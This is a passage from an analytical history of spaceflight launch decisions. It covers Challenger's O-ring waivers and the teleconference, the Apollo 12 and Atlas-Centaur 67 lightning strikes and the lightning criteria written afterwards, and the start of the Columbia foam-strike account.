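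Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that he did not regard the lack of a temperature limit for the joints as an oversight. Each project had to list the conditions its hardware could not tolerate. The booster project had listed none for air temperature, so he concluded that it had certified the boosters for the full range. That was a reasonable reading of the document, but it gave him no way to tell whether someone had tested the hardware at 31°F or nobody had considered that temperature.

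### A constraint that one manager could lift

In June 1985, engineers examining a booster from flight STS 51-B took apart the nozzle joint, which connects the exhaust nozzle to the booster's case. The primary O-ring had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded it to a depth of 0.171 inches. The gas had then eroded the secondary O-ring by 0.032 inches. Thiokol had calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, imposed a launch constraint in response, which Marshall recorded on 10 July.

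The constraint applied to STS 51-F and every flight after it. Mulloy waived it for STS 51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C, the six flights immediately before Challenger's last, STS 51-L.

Mulloy justified the waivers by arguing that a stronger leak test would catch bad O-rings. Before a flight, technicians tested the primary O-ring by pumping gas into the space between the two rings. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty in the joint could hold the pressure and hide a ring that was not sealing, and Marshall concluded that this had happened on STS 51-B. Technicians would now test at 200 pounds, enough to blow through the putty and expose a bad ring. But this left holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the O-rings. The Rogers Commission found O-ring damage in the nozzle joints on 56 percent of flights after NASA raised the test pressure from 50 to 100 pounds, and on 88 percent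 after it went to 200. Mulloy agreed at the hearings that the test could cause the damage it was meant to prevent.

The constraint also applied to the nozzle joint, while Challenger's leak was in a field joint. Marshall had opened a separate problem record for field joint damage in February 1984, but its entry under launch constraints was "none", according to documents that the Rogers Commission examined with Mulloy. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why the field joint had no constraint. She said the erosion on STS 51-B had disproved Thiokol's calculation for the nozzle joint, so the similar calculation for the field joint should have been suspect too. Mulloy replied that damage to a secondary ring was new and serious, while the engineers had seen eroded primary rings before, and those had always sealed.

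In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to propose closing problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell of Thiokol drafted a request with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, although the engineers were still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request. But the staff who kept the records had already entered it, and on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, they marked both the nozzle and field joint problems as closed. As a result, nobody raised the constraint on the nozzle joint at Challenger's readiness reviews, and the shuttle launched without a recorded waiver.

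Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers, but NASA headquarters knew about the O-ring damage. On 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed officials there on every case of O-ring erosion so far. They recommended faster work on a fix and concluded that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. Moore missed the briefing, and his deputy told him afterwards that there was no need to ground the fleet. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

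### The teleconference

On 27 January, managers scrubbed a launch attempt because of crosswinds and aimed for 9:38 the next morning. At two in the afternoon, the Mission Management Team discussed a forecast of about 11 hours in the low 20s Fahrenheit. They talked about what the cold would do to water drains, fire suppression and the eye-wash stations on the pad, but nobody mentioned the O-rings. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, heard the forecast at about the same time and called in his engineers, who were worried because it was far below any temperature for which they had flight data.

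Thiokol raised the matter with Marshall in a first teleconference at 5:45 p.m. Florida time. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy manager for Shuttle projects, understood that the company wanted a delay and advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz had heard only questions that needed study. He told the Rogers Commission that it was his decision not to take the matter to Level II.

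The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida took part, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold O-rings would take longer to seal, and compared this to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His main evidence was STS 51-C, the coldest flight so far, with O-rings at 53°F. Hot gas had passed a primary ring and blackened the grease behind it over an arc of 110 degrees.

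NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify the risk, and he could not. Someone pointed out that STS 61-A also had soot behind a primary ring, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that there was much less of it, but he could support this only with photographs and his own inspection of the parts.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. He chose 53°F because it was the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous Shuttle flight. No test had shown that the joint would fail below it. Joe Kilminster, who managed the booster programme at Thiokol, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

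Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch commit criterion "on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. He said that with a limit of 53°F, NASA might not be able to launch until April. He later could not remember exactly when he had said this, and he thought that only the people with him in Florida had heard it.

He had a point about the proposed temperature. Thiokol was asking for a limit at the edge of its experience, and after STS 51-C its own engineers had concluded that cold increased the chance of gas getting past an O-ring but that the condition was acceptable. His complaint about the timing was much weaker, because NASA had no rule against late changes. Thomas testified that NASA amended the criteria for each mission, sometimes the day before launch, and Moore testified that anyone could object to them until liftoff. His remark about waiting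 until April exaggerated the delay, since Thiokol had suggested in the first call waiting until noon or the afternoon.

### Who had to prove what

At about 10:30 p.m., Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk with his colleagues off the line. They took half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not getting through. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

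The managers gave two main reasons. Test O-rings had still sealed with cuts much deeper than the worst erosion on a field joint, and the secondary ring would be in position to seal if the primary was slow to do so. But NASA had stopped counting on the secondary ring three years earlier, at least officially. Mulloy also relied on two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than an actual booster joint.

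When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that the engineers had to show that evening that the hardware was unsafe to fly, whereas in a normal readiness review the contractor had to show that it was safe. Lund described the same reversal and said he had recognised it only several days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. Nobody could have proved it, because cold made a leak more likely but not certain. The physicist Richard Feynman remarked to Boisjoly at the hearing that only one of Challenger's six joints had failed.

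The reversal mattered so much because nobody had flight data below 53°F. Missing data is a reason to wait if the contractor has to show that a launch is safe, but it lets the launch go ahead if the contractor has to show that the launch is unsafe.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the engineering, and Mulloy denied that anyone at NASA had told them to reconsider. These accounts are compatible, because hearing that a customer is "appalled" can lead a supplier to change its position without being told to. Aerossurance notes that nobody ever found proof of the wider claim that NASA headquarters or the White House pressed for the launch.

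At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich and told him that the booster recovery ships were in heavy seas and that NASA would probably lose some of the parachutes. An advisory launch criterion on weather in the recovery area required this discussion. They did not tell him about the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that he regarded the O-rings as a project matter already resolved at his level, because the launch violated no criterion and needed no waiver.

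### The ice team and Rockwell

The next morning, between seven and nine o'clock, the ice team measured surface temperatures on the vehicle with an infrared instrument. The left booster read about 25°F. The right booster, which later leaked, read about 8°F near its lower end. The team did not report these readings because no launch criterion covered the boosters' surface temperature. Stevenson told the Rogers Commission that he had been in contact with the launch team while he was on the pad, so he could easily have passed the readings on.

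It would be unfair to blame the ice team for this, because its job was to look for ice and check temperatures against written limits. Nobody had told the team about the previous night's argument, where a reading of 8°F on the right booster would have been the most alarming number anyone had.

Ice on the launch tower was a separate problem. Crews had left water trickling through the pad's pipes overnight to keep them from freezing, and the wind had spread it over the tower. Icicles up to two feet long hung at the level where the astronauts boarded. Rockwell International, which built the orbiter, worried that falling ice might damage the tiles that protected it during re-entry. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's Shuttle division, told his two managers in Florida to make sure NASA knew Rockwell considered the launch unsafe.

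At a nine o'clock meeting, Kennedy's engineers presented calculations showing that the ice would fall too far from the orbiter to hit it. They had not included *aspiration*, the rush of air that the boosters suck in at ignition, because they did not know how large it would be. Rockwell's engineers had no data on it either, and it was one of their main concerns.

Aldrich then asked each party for its position. Robert Glaysher of Rockwell remembered answering that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered that Rockwell would not give an unqualified "go", because the ice added a small risk that nobody could quantify, but did not ask him to stop. Another NASA manager said the answer had not sounded like a normal Rockwell no-go. Richard Smith, the director of Kennedy, told the Commission that Rockwell had not supported the launch but had not objected to it either.

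Rockwell's answer was a no-go under Keyser's definition of a "go" as a statement of confidence. Aldrich treated it as less than an objection and went ahead. If he had insisted on "go" or "no-go", Rockwell would have had to choose. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and did not think that NASA had overridden a clear no-go. It also found that the ice had not caused the accident, but it criticised NASA for again appearing to ask a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, told Petrone that "maybe" was not an answer in the launch conferences he knew.

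### The flights left out of the comparison

The best evidence for a temperature limit was in NASA's flight records, but nobody assembled it in time. During the teleconference, the managers compared the temperatures of the flights with O-ring damage. These ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern, and the soot on STS 61-A at 75°F seemed to rule out cold as the cause.

They left out the flights without damage. When the Rogers Commission included those flights, it found O-ring damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. To find out whether damage is more likely in the cold, an engineer needs to count the flights with and without damage at each temperature.

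One of the 20 warmer flights should not count, because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. That leaves 23 flights, seven of them with damaged field joints. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven is:

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004, or about 1 in 250

This overstates the case a little, because investigators drew the line between cold and warm flights after the accident. The leak test is a more serious complication. All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure on the field joints to 200 pounds, so the holes in the putty might explain some of the damage. The Commission's table of O-ring damage allows a check on this, and also shows what happens when the nozzle joints are included:

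| Joints and flights compared | Damaged, 63°F or below | Damaged, 66°F or above | Chance of this many cold flights with damage if temperature made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all inspected flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 1 in 250 |
| Field joints, only flights after the higher test pressure | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1 in 90 |
| Field and nozzle joints, all inspected flights | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | 1 in 9 |

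The pattern remains among flights with the same test pressure. It nearly disappears when the nozzle joints are included, because they were damaged in warm weather too. An engineer who looked at all O-ring damage together, as Marshall and Thiokol often did in their briefings, could easily have missed it.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used data from the same 23 flights to estimate the risk the managers had taken. They fitted a curve for the chance of O-ring damage at each temperature, then estimated how likely such damage was to lead to a catastrophic leak. They put the chance of a catastrophic field joint failure at 13 percent or more at 31°F, the joint temperature usually given for Challenger's launch, and at about 2 percent at 60°F. The 13 percent figure is rough because it depends on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest previous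 flight. The joint that failed may also have been colder than 31°F. The Space Review cites a later Thiokol calculation that put it at about 16°F, because it was close to a strut connected to the tank of super-cold propellant.

These numbers would probably have stopped the launch. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if that limit had been in the criteria, and Hardy had said he would not overrule Thiokol. Thiokol's engineers had no answer that evening to the example of STS 61-A, and the undamaged flights would have given them one. But Aerossurance points out that it is unclear how much of this data anyone had in one place, and the engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts.

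### Did the waivers break NASA's rules?

The Rogers Commission found that the waivers had come at the expense of flight safety, and that nothing had required all levels of management to consider them. Feynman compared the reasoning behind them to Russian roulette, because each flight that survived O-ring damage made the next one seem safer.

Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She expected to find misconduct, which she defined as breaking rules, so she studied the three most controversial cases in the Commission's report. In passages Aerossurance quotes, she says all three were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". She also rejected the comparison with Russian roulette, because engineers had analysed the damage after each flight and convinced themselves that the next would be safe. She called this process the normalization of deviance.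 Schedule and budget pressure encouraged it, and the reporting system hid it by removing detail at each level.

Much of the Commission's evidence supports her. Somebody had written on Marshall's record of the constraint that the project manager could lift it, and an engineer in the booster office had initialled the record for each flight. Mulloy's reasons for flying had a precedent. When NASA first accepted erosion of the field joints in 1984, it relied on a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches and on a test in which a ring with a cut of 0.095 inches had still sealed. The margin was about 5 percent, in a part that the designers had never expected hot gas to touch.

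Engineers no longer treated later damage within that limit as unexpected. Aldrich found that the booster project had stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly, so it no longer sent him reports on it. After STS 51-C, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that named cold as a factor. By the time the analysis reached Level I, it was a single chart that did not mention temperature.

But Vaughan's claim that everyone followed the rules, at least as Aerossurance quotes it, is too strong. A 1980 Marshall guideline kept a constraint in force until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy cleared flights while accepting that the erosion might recur. The Rogers Commission also found that Marshall did not report launch constraints to Level II, although NASA's procedures required it to. The 1980 guideline also called for a constraint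 on the field joint, which was an open problem in the most critical category, but Marshall never imposed one.

Part of the trouble was that people disagreed about what a constraint was. Mulloy thought it required him to discuss the problem at the next readiness review. Russell, at Thiokol, thought it prevented a launch until everyone agreed that the problem was under control. Under Mulloy's definition, a constraint could stay in force for years without stopping a flight.

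Vaughan explains why people acted as they did more convincingly than the Commission does, but the Commission is right that they broke a reporting rule. Obeying that rule might have helped, because Aldrich would have heard about the constraint in July 1985. The deeper fault was that the rules let the same manager impose a constraint, decide what it meant and waive it, and replacing Mulloy with someone more careful would not have changed that.

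### Temperature limits after Challenger

NASA did not fly the Shuttle again for almost three years. Engineers redesigned the field joint and put electric heaters around it, so the O-rings' temperature no longer depended on the weather.

NASA also rewrote the criteria for air temperature. The old limit ignored how long the hardware had been standing in the cold. Under the later Shuttle rules, crews could not begin loading propellant if the air had averaged less than 41°F over the previous 24 hours. After loading began, the countdown could not continue if the air stayed below a minimum temperature, which varied with wind and humidity, for more than 30 minutes. The upper limit remained 99°F.

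Artemis II, NASA's 2026 crewed flight around the Moon, used boosters derived from the Shuttle's, and its launch criteria follow the same pattern. Crews could not begin loading propellant if the 24-hour average temperature was below 41.4°F at two heights on the launch pad. From then until liftoff, the minimum temperature was between 38 and 49°F, depending on wind and humidity, compared with 36°F when Challenger lifted off.

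## Apollo 12 and Atlas-Centaur 67: the lightning rules

Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice during its ascent in November 1969, and NASA then wrote rules on which clouds a rocket must not enter. NASA still lost an Atlas-Centaur rocket to lightning on 26 March 1987, fourteen months after the Challenger accident. Unlike Challenger's launch team, which had no limit for the temperature of the booster joints, the Atlas-Centaur team had a cloud criterion, but it launched into heavy rain without establishing that the flight path met it.

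### Two strikes on Apollo 12

Apollo 12, the second mission to land on the Moon, lifted off at 11:22 a.m. on 14 November 1969, while a cold front was crossing Kennedy Space Center. Light rain was falling, and some clouds within 30 miles reached 23,000 feet, but nobody had observed lightning in the hours before liftoff. *Analysis of Apollo 12 Lightning Incident* (Godfrey, Mathews and McDivitt, 1970) reports that the first strike came 36.5 seconds into the flight, when the rocket was at about 6,400 feet. One branch of the strike reached the ground about 100 feet from the launch tower. The second strike came at 52 seconds, at about 14,400 feet, and stayed within the clouds.

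The first strike disconnected all three fuel cells powering the command module. Each had an electronic switch designed to disconnect it if too much current flowed. The switch could also trip if the voltage jumped by about 500 volts in a microsecond, which lightning can cause. The fuel cells were unharmed, but the spacecraft was now running on two batteries meant for re-entry, and its voltage dropped. The low voltage shut down the signal conditioning equipment, which handled most of the electrical power measurements.

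Controllers in Houston lost telemetry at the same moment. They first thought the rocket's exhaust was blocking the radio signal, but dropped that theory when the crew reported a panel of warning lights. Then the second strike sent the spacecraft's guidance platform, its reference for direction, tumbling at about 35 degrees a second. The Saturn V rocket had its own guidance system and stayed on course.

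Kranz and Covington wrote that the ground picked up the signal again at 60 seconds, but with little information about the electrical system. John Aaron, the controller for that system, asked the crew to switch to the secondary signal conditioning equipment. They did so at 98 seconds, and all the telemetry came back. Aaron could now see that the fuel cells were disconnected, and he asked the crew to reset them. Two were working again at 144 seconds and the third at 171.

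After Apollo 12 reached orbit, the crew and controllers began preparing for the engine burn that would send it to the Moon. They had good evidence about most of the spacecraft, because the fuel cells were running normally and the electrical readings had recovered. The only permanent damage was to nine nonessential sensors. The lunar module was harder to judge because its instruments had been off during the launch. Damage was unlikely because it sat inside a protective adapter. The crew could also check it on the way to the Moon, before they had to depend on it, and when they did, they found nothing wrong.

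### How a rocket triggers lightning

Until then, launch teams had worried about lightning striking a rocket in flight only when there was natural lightning near the pad. Nobody had considered that the rocket itself might trigger a strike.

A cloud can hold a large electric charge without producing lightning because air is a good insulator. Near sea level, air breaks down only when the electric field reaches about 3 million volts per metre, and this threshold is somewhat lower at higher altitudes. A rocket is a long metal conductor, and its hot exhaust also conducts, so together they can form a conductor much longer than the vehicle. In their estimates, Godfrey and colleagues treated the 364-foot Apollo vehicle and its plume as a single conductor up to 1,900 feet long.

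A conductor distorts the field around it and concentrates it at both ends. At the top of the rocket, the field can be several hundred times stronger than in the surrounding cloud. With a factor of 300, for example, the cloud needs a field of only:

3,000,000 / 300 = 10,000 volts per metre

Once the air breaks down at one end of the rocket, the discharge can spread up, down or both, and develop much like natural lightning. Researchers had already triggered lightning deliberately by firing small rockets that trailed grounded wires into thunderclouds.

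Godfrey and colleagues also considered whether the rocket had charged itself by static electricity on the way up. They estimated that it could hold about 0.01 coulombs before the charge leaked into the air, and that the rocket and plume had a capacitance of about 10⁻⁸ farads. The stored energy would then be:

½ × 0.01² / 10⁻⁸ = 5,000 joules

The lightning in the photographs had released at least 100 million joules, so nearly all of the energy must have come from the clouds.

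This made the absence of lightning a poor test of whether a launch was safe. NASA needed a rule based on either the electric field or the kinds of cloud that produce strong fields, and it chose clouds. Eight instruments around the pad had recorded a rapidly changing field before the launch, but NASA planned no new instruments to judge the hazard to a rocket in flight.

The new rules prohibited flight through four kinds of cloud:

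- thunderstorm clouds, with a margin of five miles around the storm and three miles around its *anvil*, the sheet of cloud that spreads from its top
- clouds on a cold front or squall line that extended above 10,000 feet
- middle-level cloud layers at least 6,000 feet deep with the freezing level inside them
- cumulus clouds with tops at 10,000 feet or higher

The second rule would have prevented the launch of Apollo 12. The third refers to freezing because clouds where ice is forming are nearly always strongly electrified.

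NASA accepted a small remaining risk and left the spacecraft's hardware unchanged. For Apollo 13, it planned a software change to prevent a voltage spike from putting the guidance platform into the mode that had made it tumble.

### The countdown on 26 March 1987

Atlas-Centaur 67 was an uncrewed rocket carrying a communications satellite for the US Navy. According to The Space Review, the lightning criteria in force on launch day prohibited launching within three miles of a thunderstorm or observed lightning, or on a path through a thunderstorm. They also prohibited launching through 5,000 feet of cloud if any part of it was at freezing temperature.

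Thunderstorms covered much of central Florida and made it hard to collect weather data. A reconnaissance aircraft could not take off because of bad conditions at its base, and lightning drove away the helicopters that were supposed to show how close it was. Some reports from passing aircraft indicated that the flight path was reasonably clear of thunderstorms, but other data indicated that it was not.

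The team did have one direct measurement of the danger. Instruments near the pad showed electric fields as low as -7,360 volts per metre at launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rocket May Have Sustained 9 Lightning Strikes*. That was more than seven times the Shuttle's launch limit of -1,000. But NASA used these readings only for Shuttle launches, so they did not count against an Atlas.

The Air Force meteorologist finally said, "Okay, I'm go if you are." The Space Review interprets this as "I don't know", which seems right. Like Rockwell's answer about the ice on Challenger's pad, it let the managers hear agreement when the speaker was only uncertain. The meteorologist had no vote on whether to launch, and his job was to report whether the weather met each criterion. He made his "go" depend on everyone else's instead of reporting that, and nobody insisted on an answer.

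Part of the reason may be that nobody was clearly in charge. NASA had bought the rocket for the Air Force, which had bought the satellite for the Navy. General Dynamics, which built the rocket, claimed this was a commercial launch under its own control. The Air Force had a test director, but he had much less authority than on an Air Force launch. The people involved were also in different buildings, with the Air Force leaders in the range control centre, NASA's managers in the blockhouse and the telemetry centre, and the forecasters in the weather station.

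The Space Review contrasts this with an earlier Air Force attempt to launch a weather satellite from California, where the meteorologist was in the control room. A balloon had shown acceptable high-altitude winds three hours before the planned liftoff, and a last balloon was optional. The meteorologist sketched for the test director how the winds were about to change and recommended sending up the last balloon. Others protested that they already had enough data. Fifteen minutes before the planned liftoff, the balloon's results showed winds 18 percent above the rocket's limit. The test director had heard the reason for the recommendation, which was harder to arrange with people spread across Cape Canaveral.

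The protests in California arose because launch teams tended to collect data only until they had an acceptable answer, a habit that The Space Review also blames for the 1987 launch. This biases the result even if every measurement is accurate, because teams measure again only after an unfavourable reading.

### The strike and the breakup

Atlas-Centaur 67 lifted off at 4:22 p.m. and disappeared into the clouds. Drawing on the work of NASA's investigation board, Christian, Mazur and colleagues (1989) found in *The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident* that the rocket triggered a flash between cloud and ground about 48 seconds into the flight (NASA's *Lightning Strike Mishap 1987* puts it at 49 seconds). The current induced a brief signal in the wiring of the digital computer in the Centaur, the rocket's upper stage, and this ultimately caused the rocket to break up.

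Accounts of what followed differ. UPI (1987) reported three weeks after the launch that the computer had ordered the first-stage engines to swing fully to one side, which sent the rocket tumbling, and that all data stopped at 52 seconds. The Space Review says the rocket turned hard right at 59 seconds and the range safety officer sent a destruct command at 70.7 seconds, but that, according to telemetry, the rocket never received it. UPI's sequence is more likely. If the data stopped at 52 seconds, no telemetry could show what the rocket received at 70.7 seconds.

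The Space Review also claims that the lightning turned a brief signal into a steering command by changing a single word, one stored unit of data, in the guidance program. This would connect the electrical disturbance that Christian and colleagues described with the engine command that UPI reported, but the article gives no source for the claim.

If a word did change, the fault was harder to catch than the one on Apollo 12's Saturn V. The first strike in 1969 made one of the Saturn's angle readings jump by 2.8 degrees in 40 milliseconds. The Saturn's computer allowed a change of only 0.4 degrees in that time, so it rejected the reading and used the previous one. A check like this can catch a bad measurement but may miss a change in the program that uses the measurements.

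### Whether the team broke the criteria

Busse, the chairman of the investigation board, at first said that as far as he knew the team had violated no restriction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket*. He gave the limit for lightning as five miles from the pad, while The Space Review gives three. The strike he described, 16 minutes before launch, was 17.8 miles away, outside both limits, and he knew of none within five miles.

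Busse spoke before his full board had met. The board later found "no convincing evidence" that the team had met the criterion on avoiding electrical hazards, according to *The Cape, Chapter 3, Section 6*, part of a history of launches from Cape Canaveral. This is weaker than a finding that the flight path broke the criterion. The board faulted the team for launching without knowing whether it had met the criterion, which is a fairer criticism given that the data conflicted during the countdown.

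The Space Review goes further and argues that the old restrictions were adequate and the team ignored them. That is probably true of the cloud restriction. The rocket flew into thick cloud and heavy rain, and General Dynamics' launch conductor reportedly looked up as he left the blockhouse afterwards and said, "What? I launched into this?" A team that took the 5,000-foot criterion seriously would have waited for better data.

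But the criteria were weak too. The limits on distance from lightning gave little protection, because a rocket can trigger lightning itself, and Atlas launches had no electric field limit. With one, the team could have used a reading from an instrument that was working when the aircraft and helicopters were not.

### A different burden of proof

The investigators recommended that the written instructions state the duties of weather officers and launch directors unambiguously. Scientists also reviewed the criteria themselves. The 1988 proposal for the Shuttle, which the National Academies reprinted, was stricter than either earlier set:

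| Hazard | Apollo rules, 1970 | Atlas-Centaur criteria, March 1987 | Shuttle proposal, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick cloud | 6,000 feet or more, with the freezing level inside | 5,000 feet, with any part at freezing temperature | 4,500 feet or more, with any part between 0 and -20°C |
| Thunderstorm | Within 5 miles, or 3 miles of its anvil | Within 3 miles | Within 10 nautical miles, including the anvil |
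| Observed lightning | Not among the new rules | Within 3 miles | Within 10 nautical miles in the last 30 minutes, unless the weather that caused it has moved away |
| Electric field at the ground | No limit | No limit for this rocket | 1,000 volts per metre within 5 nautical miles in the last 15 minutes, with narrow exceptions |

The proposal also required the weather officer to have "clear and convincing evidence" that the launch violated none of these constraints. This requirement matters more than any of the distances, because an officer who does not know whether the flight path is clear has to report that the criterion is not met, which stops the launch. Thiokol's engineers had faced the opposite requirement the night before Challenger's launch, when they had to prove that launching was unsafe.

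NASA kept the requirement in the weather section of its later Shuttle launch criteria and applied the same principle to individual measurements. One test used a cloud's thickness and the strength of its radar echo to judge whether a rocket could safely pass through or near it. If forecasters could not determine the height of the cloud top, they had to assume 60,000 feet. If they could not calculate the average radar echo, they had to use the maximum. Missing data therefore led to a more pessimistic answer, whereas the Atlas-Centaur team had been able to choose the more favourable reports.

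Under the same section, the weather constraints "shall not be waived". This ban alone would not have stopped the Atlas-Centaur 67 launch, because nobody asked for a waiver. The team treated the criterion as met without establishing that it was. A ban on waivers works only with a rule on who must show compliance and how good the evidence must be.

NASA could keep such a strict ban because it had written the acceptable exceptions into the criteria. For example, the team normally had to wait 30 minutes after lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path. They could launch sooner if three conditions held: the cloud that produced the lightning was more than 10 nautical miles from the flight path, a working instrument for measuring the electric field was within 5 nautical miles of each discharge, and the field had stayed below 1,000 volts per metre for 15 minutes. A waiver granted during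 a countdown might have allowed the same launch, but specialists had settled these conditions before the countdown began.

The current criteria also apply outside NASA. NASA (2023) publishes them as a technical standard, and the US Space Force and the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, refer to it in their own requirements. An advisory panel of specialists in atmospheric electricity develops the criteria. If it is unclear which criterion applies to a cloud, the launch operator must apply every one that might. A NASA programme may adapt the requirements with formal approval but must document the change in its own requirements.

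### What the protection costs

NASA expected the Apollo rules to have little effect on whether it could launch on time. Godfrey and colleagues estimated that they would reduce the chance of meeting a launch window by "a few percent". In a related analysis of past weather at the Cape, they found that a ban on launching in rain would add two to four percentage points to the chance of a delay. A three-hour launch window roughly halved the chance of a delay, because the weather had time to improve.

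The later criteria are much stricter and cause teams to miss more launch opportunities. McNamara, Roeder and Merceret (2010) wrote in *The 2009 update to the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* that the lightning criteria may have become the leading weather cause of delays and scrubs at Cape Canaveral. Many of these delays are probably short. In September 1989, when the next Atlas-Centaur carrying a satellite of the same series flew, the team extended the final planned hold by 44 minutes for weather, then launched successfully.

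The Atlas-Centaur rocket lost in 1987 cost $78 million, and its satellite cost $83 million. If a scrubbed attempt cost $1 million, a figure used only for illustration, losing both would cost as much as 161 scrubs. A purely financial comparison like this would be inadequate for a crewed launch.

NASA's 2023 standard states that no rocket launched in the United States has triggered or intercepted lightning since Atlas-Centaur 67. That record is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because triggered strikes were rare under the old rules too. Apollo 12 and Atlas-Centaur 67 were the only two known cases in the 29 years after the first American satellite launch in 1958. At the same rate, there would have been about 2.5 more by September 2023, and the probability of none by luck alone is:

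e^(-2.5) ≈ 0.08, or about 1 in 12

This calculation ignores changes in how often rockets flew, and some early strikes may have gone unnoticed. The better argument for the criteria is physical. A long conductor can start lightning in a cloud that would otherwise produce none, and the criteria keep rockets away from the clouds where that is likely.

Better measurements can also recover some of the lost launch opportunities. Under the current standard, if a cloud's type or distance alone would forbid a launch, the operator can use field instruments and radar to show that the cloud is harmless. The operator must then count all applicable readings, including unfavourable ones, and may not switch off an instrument to make the launch appear to comply.

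## Columbia: foam damage with no response decided in advance

A launch team can wait for lightning to pass, but when controllers learn of damage during ascent, the vehicle is already flying. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank of the Space Shuttle Columbia and hit the left wing. NASA had no prepared response. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

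Apollo 13's controllers knew within minutes that they had an emergency. Columbia flew almost normally for 16 days, so finding the damage required someone to decide to look for it.

### A requirement that no flight met

The external tank held liquid oxygen at -297°F and liquid hydrogen at -423°F. Without foam insulation, thick ice would have formed on the outside and could have damaged the orbiter if it fell. Falling foam could also damage the orbiter, so NASA's specification, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints, allowed no debris from the tank's critical zone except material that normally wore away as the tank heated up during ascent.

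The orbiter's designers relied on this requirement. They covered its underside with tiles and the front edges of its wings with panels of *reinforced carbon-carbon*, a heat-resistant composite. The tiles and panels only had to withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a one-ounce weight dropped from just over an inch.

No Shuttle flight met the debris requirements. After the first one, in 1981, technicians replaced more than 300 tiles. Over the life of the programme, orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. Because the orbiters kept landing safely, engineers and managers came to see foam damage as something to repair between flights, another case of the normalization of deviance. In his testimony to the Rogers Commission, Aldrich cited foam damage as an example of how well the programme managed risk.

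The way NASA closed its records made this easier. When it classified a problem as an *in-flight anomaly*, a named organisation had to resolve it before the next launch or prove it was no threat. In 1983, STS-7 lost a 19-inch piece of foam from the left *bipod ramp*, a wedge of foam shaped by hand where the tank attached to the front of the orbiter. NASA closed the anomaly after technicians repaired the tiles, and the closing documents did not mention correcting the cause of the foam loss.

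In 1992, STS-50 lost a 26-inch piece of foam from the same place. One office closed its anomaly report by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another wrote that foam loss was not a safety issue. Under NASA's definitions, an accepted risk was a known danger that nobody could completely eliminate, while "not a safety issue" meant there was no danger to the crew or vehicle. The Board found that managers later confused the two labels.

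NASA had handled one earlier strike very differently. In December 1988, debris from the nose of a booster hit Atlantis about 85 seconds into STS-27R. The next day, Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the orbiter with a camera on its robot arm. The commander, Robert Gibson, thought the damage looked like a shotgun blast. After the landing, engineers counted 707 dents and found a tile missing. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie under the gap, and Gibson believed that hot gas might otherwise have burned through. Despite this near miss and the precedent of an in-flight inspection, 14 years later no flight rule required an inspection after a strike.

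### The foam loss on STS-112

On 7 October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, STS-112 lost a 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of foam from the left bipod ramp. The foam struck the ring connecting a booster to the tank and left a hole about three inches deep in the ring's insulation. The engineers who reviewed launch film recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier bipod loss it knew about.

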